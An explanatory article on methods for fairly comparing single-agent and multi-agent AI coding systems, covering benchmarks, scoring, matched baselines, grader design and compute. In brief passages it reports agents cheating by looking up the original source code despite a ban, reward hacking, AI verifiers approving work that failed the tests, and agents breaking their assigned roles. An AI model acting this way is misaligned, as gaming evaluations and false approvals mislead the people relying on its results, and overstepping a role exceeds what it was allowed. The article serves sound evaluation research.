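# Comparing single-agent and multi-agent AI systems fairly on multi-step software tasks

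## Single agents, agent teams and the difference in their scores

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a shell or a file editor, and reading the results. Developers can give a task to one agent or to a team of agents. The coding products Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, offer both options, and a user can start a team by adding a sentence to the prompt.

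To find out whether a single agent or a team of agents does better, developers usually run both on the same benchmark and compare the scores. But the team nearly always differs from the single agent in more than the number of agents. It tends to use several times as much computation, and it may get different instructions or see different information. On its own, a higher score for the team is therefore weak evidence that teamwork produced it.

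### The loop and the harness

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h<sub>t</sub>*, which initially holds only the task. The model chooses an action from that history, *a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*h<sub>t</sub>*), and the environment returns an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>* = *E*(*a<sub>t</sub>*). The pair (*a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is added to the end of the history, and the next step begins. For a bug report, the first action might be to search for a function name, the observation a list of five files, and the second action to open one of them. After enough steps the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and some of it has to be removed.

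The harness is the software around the model that keeps this loop running. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Some harnesses are minimal. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the bash command line. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus 2, the reference agent for a suite of terminal tasks, as sending keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open. Commercial harnesses can do more, including starting other agents.

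A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing only the harness can move the score by several points. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, an evaluation company, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex.

### What counts as a team

In a single-agent setup, one agent does the whole task in one running conversation. Kim and colleagues also count an agent that criticises and revises its own work as single-agent, because all the decisions still come from one loop. In a multi-agent setup, or team, two or more agents with separate conversations share one task and exchange messages or files. The disadvantage is that a team member has only what the others put into a message or file, usually in compressed form, while a single agent has its whole history available, up to the limit of the context window.

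Coding teams mostly take one of three forms.

**A lead agent with subagents.** The lead agent divides the task, starts subagents to do the parts, and combines the results. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The lead agent starts each subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent shares the lead agent's files and container (an isolated software environment) but has its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. The lead agent may then send it more work. In the paper's main setup, the lead agent could run up to 20 subagents at once, or none.

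In a team with **fixed roles**, the developer decides in advance which agent does what. A planner breaks the task into steps, an executor carries them out, and a verifier checks the result and may send it back. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes planners, workers and evaluators as the common configuration.

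With **independent attempts**, several agents work on the task without seeing one another's output, and a last step combines the results by voting, merging, or choosing the best candidate. Kim and colleagues used a deliberately weak version, in which the last step joins the outputs without comparing them, so that any gain would come from parallel exploration and not from error correction. For code, choosing one candidate is often the natural option because two different patches to the same function rarely merge well.

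Kim and colleagues also tested teams of peers that debate until they agree, and a hybrid in which a lead agent directs the work but the other agents may talk to each other.

### What the tasks ask for

A task suite is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Three kinds are relevant here, and they differ in how much work agents can divide among themselves.

SWE-bench is the best-known suite for fixing issues. Each task comes from a real, resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a code change. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand. A fix usually touches a few lines in one place, so a team of agents has little work to divide.

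Terminal-Bench covers command-line work such as compiling code, training a model, configuring a system, and repairing a broken environment. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that check completion, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

In the third kind, the agent must write a whole program. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has 104 tasks. In each, the agent starts with an empty workspace and one requirements document, averaging about 18,800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and must deliver an installable Python library. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks, each of which starts from a finished program. The agent can run the program but can't read its source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small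 command-line tools to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

ProgramBench and NL2Repo look similar, but extra agents can do more checking on ProgramBench because they can run the reference program to settle any doubt about the right behaviour. On NL2Repo, they have only the document to consult.

Benchmark suites go out of date quickly. As of late 2026, SWE-bench Verified has little value left as a test of the strongest models. OpenAI announced in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reporting the score. Its audit had found faulty tests and signs that every frontier model it examined had seen some of the tasks in training. Vals AI has since archived the suite, with a top score of 97%. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding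 evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Researchers still use both. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a November paper on training coding agents, reports them alongside NL2Repo and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise it continuously, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 66 tasks for version 4.0, released in August 2026, compared with 89 for version 2.1 in May. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs version 4.1 in its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, along with FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a set of software engineering tasks, and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a set of technical questions.

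Whole-program suites are currently the most useful benchmarks for comparing teams with single agents. Lyu and colleagues chose NL2Repo and ProgramBench because their study needed enough code to divide, hours of work, and enough tests to track the score as it rose. These suites also leave more room for improvement. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0 on SWE-bench Verified and 75.3 on NL2Repo. A team can beat a single agent that scores 96 by at most 4 points.

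### Hidden tests, and two ways to score them

Suites like these score the finished software with hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent cannot see. For each task, SWE-bench uses tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, as well as regression tests, which passed before and should still pass. NL2Repo uses the original project's test suite. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues had an agent explore each original program and record its behaviour as tests, with a median of 770 per task. Each test runs the new program and compares its visible behaviour with the original's.

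Because the tests are hidden, the agent has to judge when the work is done, and agents often lose points by stopping too early. Lyu and colleagues chose not to use another suite, Commit0, because it lets the agent run the scoring tests, so the agent doesn't have to judge when to stop.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. In one SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI examined, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. If both setups fail a task for this reason, their difference on it is zero, which pulls the average difference towards zero. Tests that check too little can have the same effect by passing an incomplete program along with a complete one.

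Two common ways to turn test results into a score are binary and partial scoring. Under binary scoring, which SWE-bench uses, a task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the suite's score is the share of tasks solved. Under partial scoring, each task's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the suite's score is the mean of those shares.

Partial and binary scoring can show very different gaps between a single agent and a team. Suppose a task has 770 tests and the single agent passes 760. If the team passes 769, it leads by 1.2 points under partial scoring but ties under binary scoring, because neither passed every test. If the team passes all 770, it leads by 1.3 points under partial scoring and by 100 under binary scoring.

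Yang and colleagues prefer the binary score. They argue that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of the program that works. Lyu and colleagues use the partial score on the same suite because almost no run passes every test on hard tasks, so both setups would get a binary score of zero. The partial score seems better for comparing two setups on hard tasks, as long as a 5-point lead is not taken to mean 5% more working software.

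### Uplift, and two questions it can answer

Uplift is the team's mean score minus the single agent's mean score on the same tasks, in percentage points. For *n* tasks, with *T<sub>i</sub>* the team's score on task *i* and *S<sub>i</sub>* the single agent's, both from 0 to 100:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(T_i - S_i\right)$$

Under binary scoring, each *T<sub>i</sub>* and *S<sub>i</sub>* from a single run is either 0 or 100. If a setup runs several times on a task, its score for that task is the mean of its scores across those runs. A negative uplift means the team did worse than the single agent.

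Kim and colleagues report differences in score as relative changes rather than percentage points. On a set of financial tasks, the single agent scored 34.9 and their best team scored 63.1. That is a gain of 28.2 percentage points, which they report as 80.8%.

The same formula can answer two different questions. One is whether a product is better with its team feature on. To answer it, a tester runs the product both ways, as a customer would, and doesn't correct for side effects such as the team spending more or checking its work more often, because they are part of what the customer gets. The main comparison by Lyu and colleagues is of this type. Their single agent received only the task text, while their team also received a short passage allowing the lead agent to delegate. Each run continued until the agent declared the task complete, up to a limit of four hours.

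The other question is whether dividing the work itself helps, other things being equal. Answering it requires many more controls. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons used different prompts, tools or computing budgets for different setups, so nobody could tell which of these had changed the score. In their own experiments, they kept prompts and tools the same and matched the total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent.

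In the passage they added for the team, Lyu and colleagues also told the lead agent to "integrate and verify" what the subagents contributed. They gave the single agent no added reminder to verify anything. This small difference in wording is fine for the product question, because the passage is how a user turns the feature on. It matters for the causal question, because some of the uplift may have come from the instruction to verify.

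An invented case shows how far this can go. A company runs its coding product on 100 tasks with binary scoring. The single agent solves 60 and the team solves 70, an uplift of 10 points. The run logs then turn out to look like this:

| Condition | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A mid-priced model | A stronger model as lead agent, the mid-priced one for subagents |
| Instructions | The task text | The task text, plus "test every feature before you finish" |
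| Information | The specification | The specification and sample outputs |
| Tools | A shell | A shell and a web browser |
| Compute | $2 per task | $7 per task |
| Attempts | One | Three, from which a verifier picks |
| Stopping rule | The agent stops when it reports that it is done | The lead agent continues until the verifier approves |
| Grader | Last month's tests | This month's tests, with some over-strict ones removed |

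Any one of these rows could account for all 10 points. To see how the number of attempts could do so, suppose the suite contains 27 tasks, each of which the single agent solves half the time. With one attempt per task, it solves between 13 and 14 on average. With three independent attempts, at least one succeeds 7 times in 8, so a verifier that always picks a correct attempt when there is one raises the average to between 23 and 24. The single agent therefore solves about 10 more tasks without any division of work.

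The browser could also explain the 10-point difference. When Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access on ProgramBench but explicitly banned cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. And if the new grader dropped tests that had been rejecting correct programs, rescoring the single agent's old work might raise its score by the same 10 points.

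Some rows cannot be made equal, because some differences are part of what a team is. A lead agent sends a subagent instructions that the single agent never receives, and a subagent starts with an empty conversation by design. Anyone asking the causal question has to decide beforehand which differences count as teamwork and hold the others fixed.

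## Giving both setups the same task, tools and grader

A matched baseline is a single agent with the same model, tools, information, grader and stated budget as the multi-agent team. Building one is hard because the two setups can differ in undocumented ways. For example, one container may have more memory, or one prompt may mention a file that the grader checks for.

### Model and task text

Both setups should use the same dated version of the model, with the same settings. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is easy to overlook because the harness may control it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes that some harnesses fix or adjust the effort, and that an evaluator can't always correct for this. If turning on a team feature also raises the effort, the score may go up because of the extra reasoning rather than the teamwork.

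Logs can list the wrong model. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a Claude Code team whose logs labelled the agents "sonnet", the name of an Anthropic model. But a translation layer was sending the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers confirmed with the provider.

A team can also use a different model for each role, which a single agent cannot. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams made up of a planner, an executor and a verifier, tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles. On 25 tasks, with three runs each, the pass rates ranged from 10.7% to 26.7%. Much of that spread may be luck, because each rate is based on only 75 runs and the ranking changed a lot from one run to the next. Still, a developer who compares the best of 27 teams with one single agent has given the team 27 chances to score well.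 The developer should at least try the single agent with each of the same three models and use the best result.

The task description should be identical word for word, and advice about how to work should go to both setups or to neither. Such advice often sits in the role prompts. In TeamBench, the Planner's prompt includes an instruction to highlight hidden constraints and edge cases, while the single agent's prompt contains no such hint. (Kim, Kim and colleagues also tested single agents with extra instructions to plan.)

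### Tools and engineering quality

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that people who build single agents put most of their effort into tools, while people who build multi-agent teams concentrate on the workflow and often use simpler tools. When they tried two team frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents could not freely use the Bash command line to set up their environment, and this made the code worse. A comparison between MetaGPT and a single agent with a good shell would therefore partly measure the difference in shell access.

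In one study, three workflows were rebuilt on the same open-source harness, SWE-agent, with the same tools and a cap of 200 steps per task. The single agent wrote, tested and debugged code in a loop. In one team, a developer wrote all the code, then a tester wrote tests and fixed what failed. The other team added a designer, who wrote a design document before the developer started. Each setup built 50 Python projects from requirements documents, and the score was the share of requirements that an AI judge marked as implemented in all three of its assessments.

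| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.46% | 42.97% | 45.72% |
| Developer and tester | 45.47% | 53.50% | 49.48% |
| Designer, developer and tester | 22.63% | 32.79% | 27.71% |

With the engineering held equal, the team of a developer and a tester beat the single agent by 3.8 points, while the other team lost to it by 18. The 3.8-point gain averages two very different results, a gain of 10.5 points with Pro and a loss of 3 with Flash. Neither of those two figures is very reliable, because there were only 50 projects.

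Zeng and colleagues suspect that the designer caused the 18-point loss. The developer could still read the original requirements but seems to have treated the design document as the authority, so any mistake in the design ended up in the code. If so, the loss is a real effect of dividing the work, which a fair comparison should detect.

Rebuilding has a drawback, though. SWE-agent was originally a single-agent harness, and Zeng and colleagues reduced collaboration to a handoff from one agent to the next. A team framework with richer communication might have done better than these stripped-down versions.

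### BenchAgent: one framework for seven workflows

Fu and colleagues applied the same idea more broadly. Their framework, BenchAgent, contains a single agent called BenchAgent Core and new implementations of six published team designs: EvoAgent, LLM-Debate, ChatEval, Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen. The designs vary widely. For example, LLM-Debate has agents argue over candidate answers, while EvoAgent uses an evolutionary method to search for better agent prompts.

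| Part of the setup | Same for all seven | Left to each workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Task set and input format | How each role uses the input |
| Model | The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, with common settings | Role prompts; number and order of calls |
| Tools | The tools available on each benchmark | Which role uses which tool |
| Step limits | 15 steps for the main loop and 10 for a search helper, per execution of Core | How many times to execute Core |
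| Grader | Answer format and scoring rules | How several proposals become one answer |

The step limits apply to each execution of Core, and a team can execute Core many times. BenchAgent therefore equalises the conditions under which agents work, but not the total work they do. Fu and colleagues record each workflow's token count and treat it as a result, alongside accuracy.

Each configuration answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, in three separate runs. The single agent got 76.65% right on average. EvoAgent got 79.70%, beating the single agent by about 3 points in every run, but used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five teams scored between 1.71 and 8.76 points lower than the single agent.

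The pooled score is weak evidence about whether teams help with software, because only 472 of the 3,302 questions involve writing code. Those questions come from two of the ten benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python functions rather than work on a whole codebase. On those two, the single agent scored 73.1%, calculated from the published counts, and five of the six teams did better, with LLM-Debate highest at 79.0%. EvoAgent's overall lead comes mostly from other benchmarks. Its net gain is about 100 correct answers per run, about 65 of them on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles.

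Fu and colleagues tested their own implementations of the published teams, so a low score for "AutoGen" here doesn't show how well AutoGen would do as its developers would run it. The main results also come from one model, which is old by late 2026, and a smaller check suggests that the model matters. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and tool use, three of the six teams beat the single agent when the model was GPT-4.1, but all six lost to it when the model was Qwen3-32B. Each comparison was run only once.

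The Claude Code team answered the same GAIA questions, also with GPT-4.1, and got 66.67% right, compared with 46.67% for the best BenchAgent team and 37.58% for the single agent. Fu and colleagues treat this result as a separate case study and don't attribute the 29-point lead over the single agent to teamwork, because Claude Code had a different harness, limits and way of batching the questions, any of which could have produced the gap.

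### Container resources and time limits

Coding agents install packages, compile programs and run test suites, so the machine they work on can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured this effect. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six configurations, with the same Claude model and harness each time. The strictest configuration set both a container's guaranteed memory and the limit at which the system kills it to the benchmark's recommended amount, while the loosest had no limit. The score rose by 6 percentage points from strictest to loosest (p < 0.01), and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

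Crashes explain only part of the 6 points. As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the change in score stayed within the noise because most of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because agents succeeded with approaches that a smaller container could not support. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution.

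The effect of more memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic varied the container's limits but not the number of agents. A team could plausibly be more sensitive to these limits than a single agent. If four subagents share a container and all run the test suite at once, they may exceed a memory limit that one agent would never reach. If each agent has its own container of standard size, the team has several times the single agent's memory. Giving both setups the same size of container can therefore put either one at a disadvantage, depending on whether the harness makes the team share a container.

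The simplest solution is to set the resource limits high enough that neither setup reaches them, and then check the logs for killed containers. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers similarly ran the tasks with a lot of spare capacity and chose settings that did not affect the scores.

Version 4.0 also gives every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. A tight time limit would favour a team whose agents work in parallel, since a single agent has to do everything in sequence. A cap on steps per agent also favours the team, because each added agent gets its own allowance of steps.

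Even the time of day may matter. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied over the day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it did not measure this formally. Alternating between single-agent and team runs is an easy precaution. If all of one setup runs on Monday and all of the other on Tuesday, a difference in traffic could look like a difference between the setups.

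### When to stop

In BenchAgent, a run ends when the agent gives a final answer, runs out of steps or hits a runtime error. The evaluator's verdict never triggers another attempt. This matters because a setup that can retry after failing a hidden test uses information that the other setup doesn't have.

Teams often have a more generous stopping rule without anyone planning it, because a verifier can send unfinished work back.

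Zeng and colleagues suspect that stopping too early lowered the score of their single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used an average of 80 of its 200 allowed steps, whereas with the weaker Flash model it used 153 and scored higher. They did not test this explanation, and their figures suggest that it is incomplete. The developer and tester with Pro averaged 77 steps, slightly fewer than the single agent, and scored 10.5 points higher. If early stopping was the problem, the developer and tester must have overcome it by using their steps differently rather than taking more of them.

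### Who may read the specification

Information is probably the condition that researchers most often make unequal on purpose, because a study of communication needs some agents to know things that others don't. TeamBench uses operating-system permissions to enforce this difference. Each task has a full specification and a short brief. The Planner reads the specification but cannot edit files or run commands. The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only the brief and whatever the Planner sends. The Verifier reads the specification and the Executor's work and test logs, but cannot change or run anything. It writes a sign-off, or attestation, with a verdict of pass or fail. Each role has its own container, which holds only the files that role may see.

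Kim, Kim and colleagues ran tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Agents | May read the specification | May edit and run commands | May attest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Restricted | One | Nobody | The agent | Nobody |
| Full Team | Planner, Executor, Verifier | Planner and Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| Team, No Plan | Executor, Verifier | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
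| Team, No Evaluate | Planner, Executor | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

Comparing Full Team with the last two conditions shows what the Planner and the Verifier each contribute. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, on 155 tasks under partial scoring, the Planner raised the team's score by 2.4 points and the Verifier lowered it by 5.5. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), however, reanalysed released TeamBench runs of six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses used different models, tasks and scores, so the value of a verifier doesn't seem to carry over from one study to another.

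Full Team should be compared with Solo to test whether teams do better than single agents. Restricted is an unfair baseline for that claim because its agent can't read the specification. In one TeamBench task, a project combines Python, Go and Node code whose parts are written for three different folder layouts, and only the specification says which layout is correct. The Restricted agent guessed wrong and scored 0.10, the Solo agent scored 0.45, and the full team scored 1.00. The team leads the Restricted agent by 90 points, but 35 of those come from access to the specification, which a single agent could also have read. In Heng's reanalysis, the full team beat the Restricted agent by 13.4 points across all the runs, but had no significant lead over a single agent with the specification once Heng corrected for a quirk of the grader.

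The same problem can arise by accident, such as when a lead agent gets a long issue thread and the single agent a summary. Unequal web access can also have a large effect. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that one model's SWE-bench Pro score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% without access to the web or repository history.

### Measuring how much of the information gets through

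Restricted is still useful, because it shows how well an agent does when nobody passes on the specification. Kim, Kim and colleagues use it in their Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI), which measures how much of the gap between Restricted and Solo the team closes:

$$\text{TNI} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\; S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}})}$$

Here each *S* is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent scores 0.30 without the specification and 0.80 with it, and the team scores 0.60. The specification adds 0.50 to the agent's score, and the team recovers 0.30 of that, so the index is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. An index of 0 means the team did no better than an agent without the specification, and 1 means it did as well as an agent with it.

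The folder-layout task gives (1.00 − 0.10) / (0.45 − 0.10), or 2.57. The paper prints 2.00, which does not match its own formula. Perfect communication alone would normally bring a team to about 1, so a value this high must have other causes. Here, the Solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build, and the team's Verifier rejected two bad attempts.

The index becomes unstable when Solo and Restricted score almost the same. If Restricted scores 0.40 on a task, Solo 0.46 and the team 0.52, the index is 0.12 / 0.06 = 2. If Solo had scored 0.52, the index would have been 1, although nothing about the team had changed. On the folder-layout task, the same 0.06 increase in the Solo score would lower the index only from 2.57 to 2.20. The 0.05 in the formula stops the denominator from reaching zero, and Kim, Kim and colleagues summarise the index only over tasks where the gap between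 Solo and Restricted is larger than 0.05.

The index also assumes that reading the specification helps. But on TeamBench's leaderboard of 90 tasks, 6 of the 13 models did better in the Restricted condition than in Solo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the tasks as Solo, 27.8% as Restricted and 27.8% as a full team. GPT-5.4 passed 12.2%, 35.6% and 27.8%. Reading the requirements shouldn't make an agent do worse, so something else about the Solo runs probably held these models back. The full teams beat Solo by 20.0 and 15.6 points, but it is hard to credit those gains to teamwork when a single agent that never saw the specification did at least as well. A Restricted condition is therefore worth running even when nobody plans to calculate the index.

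Kim, Kim and colleagues also tried to measure directly how much information reached the Executor. They listed the key terms in each specification and looked for them in the agents' messages and tool calls, over 792 runs of 15 tasks. On average, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the terms, but the Executor's tool inputs and outputs contained only 24%. The 24% is a lower bound on how much reached the Executor, since an Executor can follow an instruction without repeating its wording. Even so, the results suggest more information is lost between the Planner's message and the Executor's actions than between the specification and the message.

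### Roles in the prompt and roles with locks

In most agent teams, only the prompts set the roles, so an agent told to verify and not edit can still edit. To test whether this matters, Kim, Kim and colleagues ran the same 25 tasks with prompt-only roles and with roles the system enforced, using models from three companies.

The pass rates were 42.7% with prompts only and 40.5% with enforcement, a difference that could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.907). Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code far less often under enforcement, 72 times compared with 256 with prompts only. But cases of the Executor doing its own planning rose from 261 to 416, and the overall share of turns that broke a role rule hardly changed (6.4% with prompts only and 6.2% with enforcement).

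Similar pass rates may be all that matters to someone choosing a product, but a researcher who says that independent verification improved the code needs to know that the Verifier checked the code rather than rewriting it. The prompt-only agents also shared one message history, so they were arguably closer to a single agent playing three roles than to a team with separate conversations. The similar scores don't prove that enforcement has no effect, because with about 150 runs in each condition, a difference of several points could easily go unnoticed.

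A third condition kept the enforced permissions but let the agents share their history. An API quota problem wiped out 48 of its 150 runs. The pass rate was 48.0% among the surviving runs, which is higher than with separate histories, but 32.7% if the missing runs count as failures, which is lower. Kim, Kim and colleagues call the result inconclusive. A tester should decide before the experiment how to treat runs that crash, and should ideally repeat them, because a team makes more calls and is more likely to hit a quota.

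### How a grading rule can create uplift

Both setups need the same version of the grader, and benchmark graders change often. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these for version 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that a change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the agents must run again, while a change in the second means the old work only needs regrading.

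The grader also has to be independent of the team. In TeamBench, Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic checks, so a team that graded itself would look much better than it was. An outside AI judge can also be swayed by seeing another grader's verdict. When three AI judges assessed 285 TeamBench runs and could see the automatic grader's verdict, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the verdict hidden, their agreement fell to 0.07. A judge comparing two setups should not see which one produced the work or whether the team's verifier approved it.

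An identical grader can still be unfair if it checks for something that only one setup would normally produce. TeamBench's default grader fails a run if any check fails, and one check requires a valid sign-off file. In a team, the Verifier writes that file. Of the core role prompts that Kim, Kim and colleagues print, only the Verifier's mentions it. Single agents often finished the work without writing the file.

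Heng's reanalysis shows how much this mattered. It covers 164 combinations of model and task for which every condition had a result.

| Grading rule | Full team | Single agent with the specification | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing sign-off counts as a failure | 35.4% | 15.9% | 19.5 points |
| A missing sign-off alone does not count as a failure | 36.0% | 31.1% | 4.9 points |

After the rule change, the single agent passed 25 more runs and the team passed one more. The team's lead shrank by about three quarters, and the remaining 4.9 points were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Nor do those points cleanly measure the effect of teamwork, because compute was not held equal in the reanalysed runs.

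The stricter rule is sometimes right. If a customer needs a signed report with every change, leaving it out is a failure, and a team that reliably produces one is better in that respect. But then the single agent's instructions have to ask for the report too. Kim, Kim and colleagues use the lenient rule for their leaderboard because, they argue, a single agent's sign-off only confirms its own work and does not measure quality. They keep both verdicts for every run so that others can calculate results under either rule.

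## Accounting for the extra compute a team uses

BenchAgent gave every workflow the same model, tools and step limits, but a team could still do far more work than the single agent, and extra work can raise a score whether one agent or several do it. Lyu and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance. If something similar holds for coding, a single agent that used as many tokens as a team might do about as well. Testing this requires a common unit for comparing the two setups, and the choice of unit can change which comes out ahead.

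### Six units of compute

| Unit | Who would choose it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (one model call and the action that follows) | A researcher who wants a limit that is easy to set in any harness | The length of a step, which may be ten words or ten thousand |
| Thinking tokens (the model's reasoning before it acts or answers) | A researcher who studies reasoning on its own | Files, tool output and messages that the agents read |
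| All tokens | A researcher who wants one total for the whole run | The large price differences between new input, cached input and output |
| Money at list price | Whoever pays the bill | How long the run takes, and later price changes |
| Elapsed time | A user with a deadline | How many agents worked in parallel |
| Energy | Someone who runs models on their own hardware or studies environmental costs | How much of the energy went into useful work |

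Token counts and dollar costs can diverge because agents repeatedly reread the same text. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far. Providers cache recently read text and charge less when the model reads it again. At the list prices Lyu and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 Sol, a million tokens cost $4 as new input, $0.40 as cached input and $20 as output.

Suppose a single agent takes 40 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The model reads 1.64 million tokens in total, of which only 80,000 are new, and the reading costs $0.94. Now suppose four subagents take 10 steps each without repeating any work. Their conversations stay short, so they read only 0.44 million tokens in total, at a cost of $0.46. The team reads about a quarter as many tokens as the single agent for about half the money. Without the discount for cached input, the costs would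 be $6.56 and $1.76, so a change in pricing alone would raise the single agent's cost from about twice the team's to almost four times.

Real teams rarely divide the work this neatly, and in the studies below they usually cost more than a single agent. But the example shows why an evaluator should publish the counts of new input, cached input and output tokens separately, so others can recalculate the cost when prices change. Lyu and colleagues instead avoided this problem by pricing all three generations of the model they tested at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so their dollar figures for the newer models measure token use rather than what a customer would have paid.

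Elapsed time does not account for parallel work. Four agents working in parallel for 10 minutes take as long as one agent working for 10 minutes, but they may do four times as much work.

Measuring compute by energy is mostly an option for people who run open models themselves, since customers of a commercial API usually cannot measure energy use. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) measured it on five software tasks, including code generation, log parsing and vulnerability detection. On average, their multi-agent workflows used 6.36 times as much energy and took 6.07 times as long as a single query to the model with no agent loop. These ratios therefore do not show how much more energy or time a team uses than a single agent. Energy and time were closely correlated (0.987 on logarithmic scales), so either measure would have led to similar conclusions.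 The correlation would probably be weaker if agents worked in parallel, because that shortens a run without reducing the work.

### Equal limits and equal use

Two setups with the same limit may still use different amounts of compute, whatever unit the limit is in. If both may spend $10 and the single agent declares the task complete after $3, the comparison is between $3 of work by one agent and up to $10 of work by a team. This may not matter to someone choosing a product, because stopping early is part of how the product behaves. But it is a problem for someone asking whether dividing the work helps, because nobody knows what the single agent would have done with the other $7.

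When the limit applies to each agent or each model call rather than to the whole setup, a team can use more compute in total than a single agent. Evaluators should therefore log what each setup actually used, in more than one unit, and report it next to the limit.

### Matching steps

Kim and colleagues set out to match the total number of steps, which they call iterations. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one setup on one of six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks involve software:

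| Setup | SWE-bench Verified | Uplift | Terminal-Bench | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% | | 34.4% | |
| Lead agent plus communication between the others | 51.1% | −1.1 | 29.4% | −5.0 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 50.6% | −1.7 | 27.8% | −6.7 |
| Debating peers | 49.4% | −2.8 | 32.2% | −2.2 |
| Independent attempts | 44.4% | −7.8 | 35.0% | +0.6 |

In the relative terms that Kim and colleagues use, the changes range from −15% to −2% on SWE-bench Verified and from −19% to +2% on Terminal-Bench. (Two of the Terminal-Bench averages are calculated from their results for individual models.)

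Each software benchmark contributed only 20 tasks, so a single task moves one model's score by 5 points. GPT-5 solved 65% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 70% in a team of debating peers, a difference of one task. The 95% interval for one model in one setup typically extends about 20 points either way. Averaging over the models makes the figures in the table steadier, but every model attempted the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection would affect all their scores.

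It is also unclear how well the matching worked. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent can take up to 10 iterations. In a team with a lead agent, three subagents can each take 3 iterations per round for up to 5 rounds, or 45 in total, and three debating peers can take 27 in total. Single agents used an average of 7.2 turns, while the averages for the four kinds of team ranged from 11.4 to 44.3.

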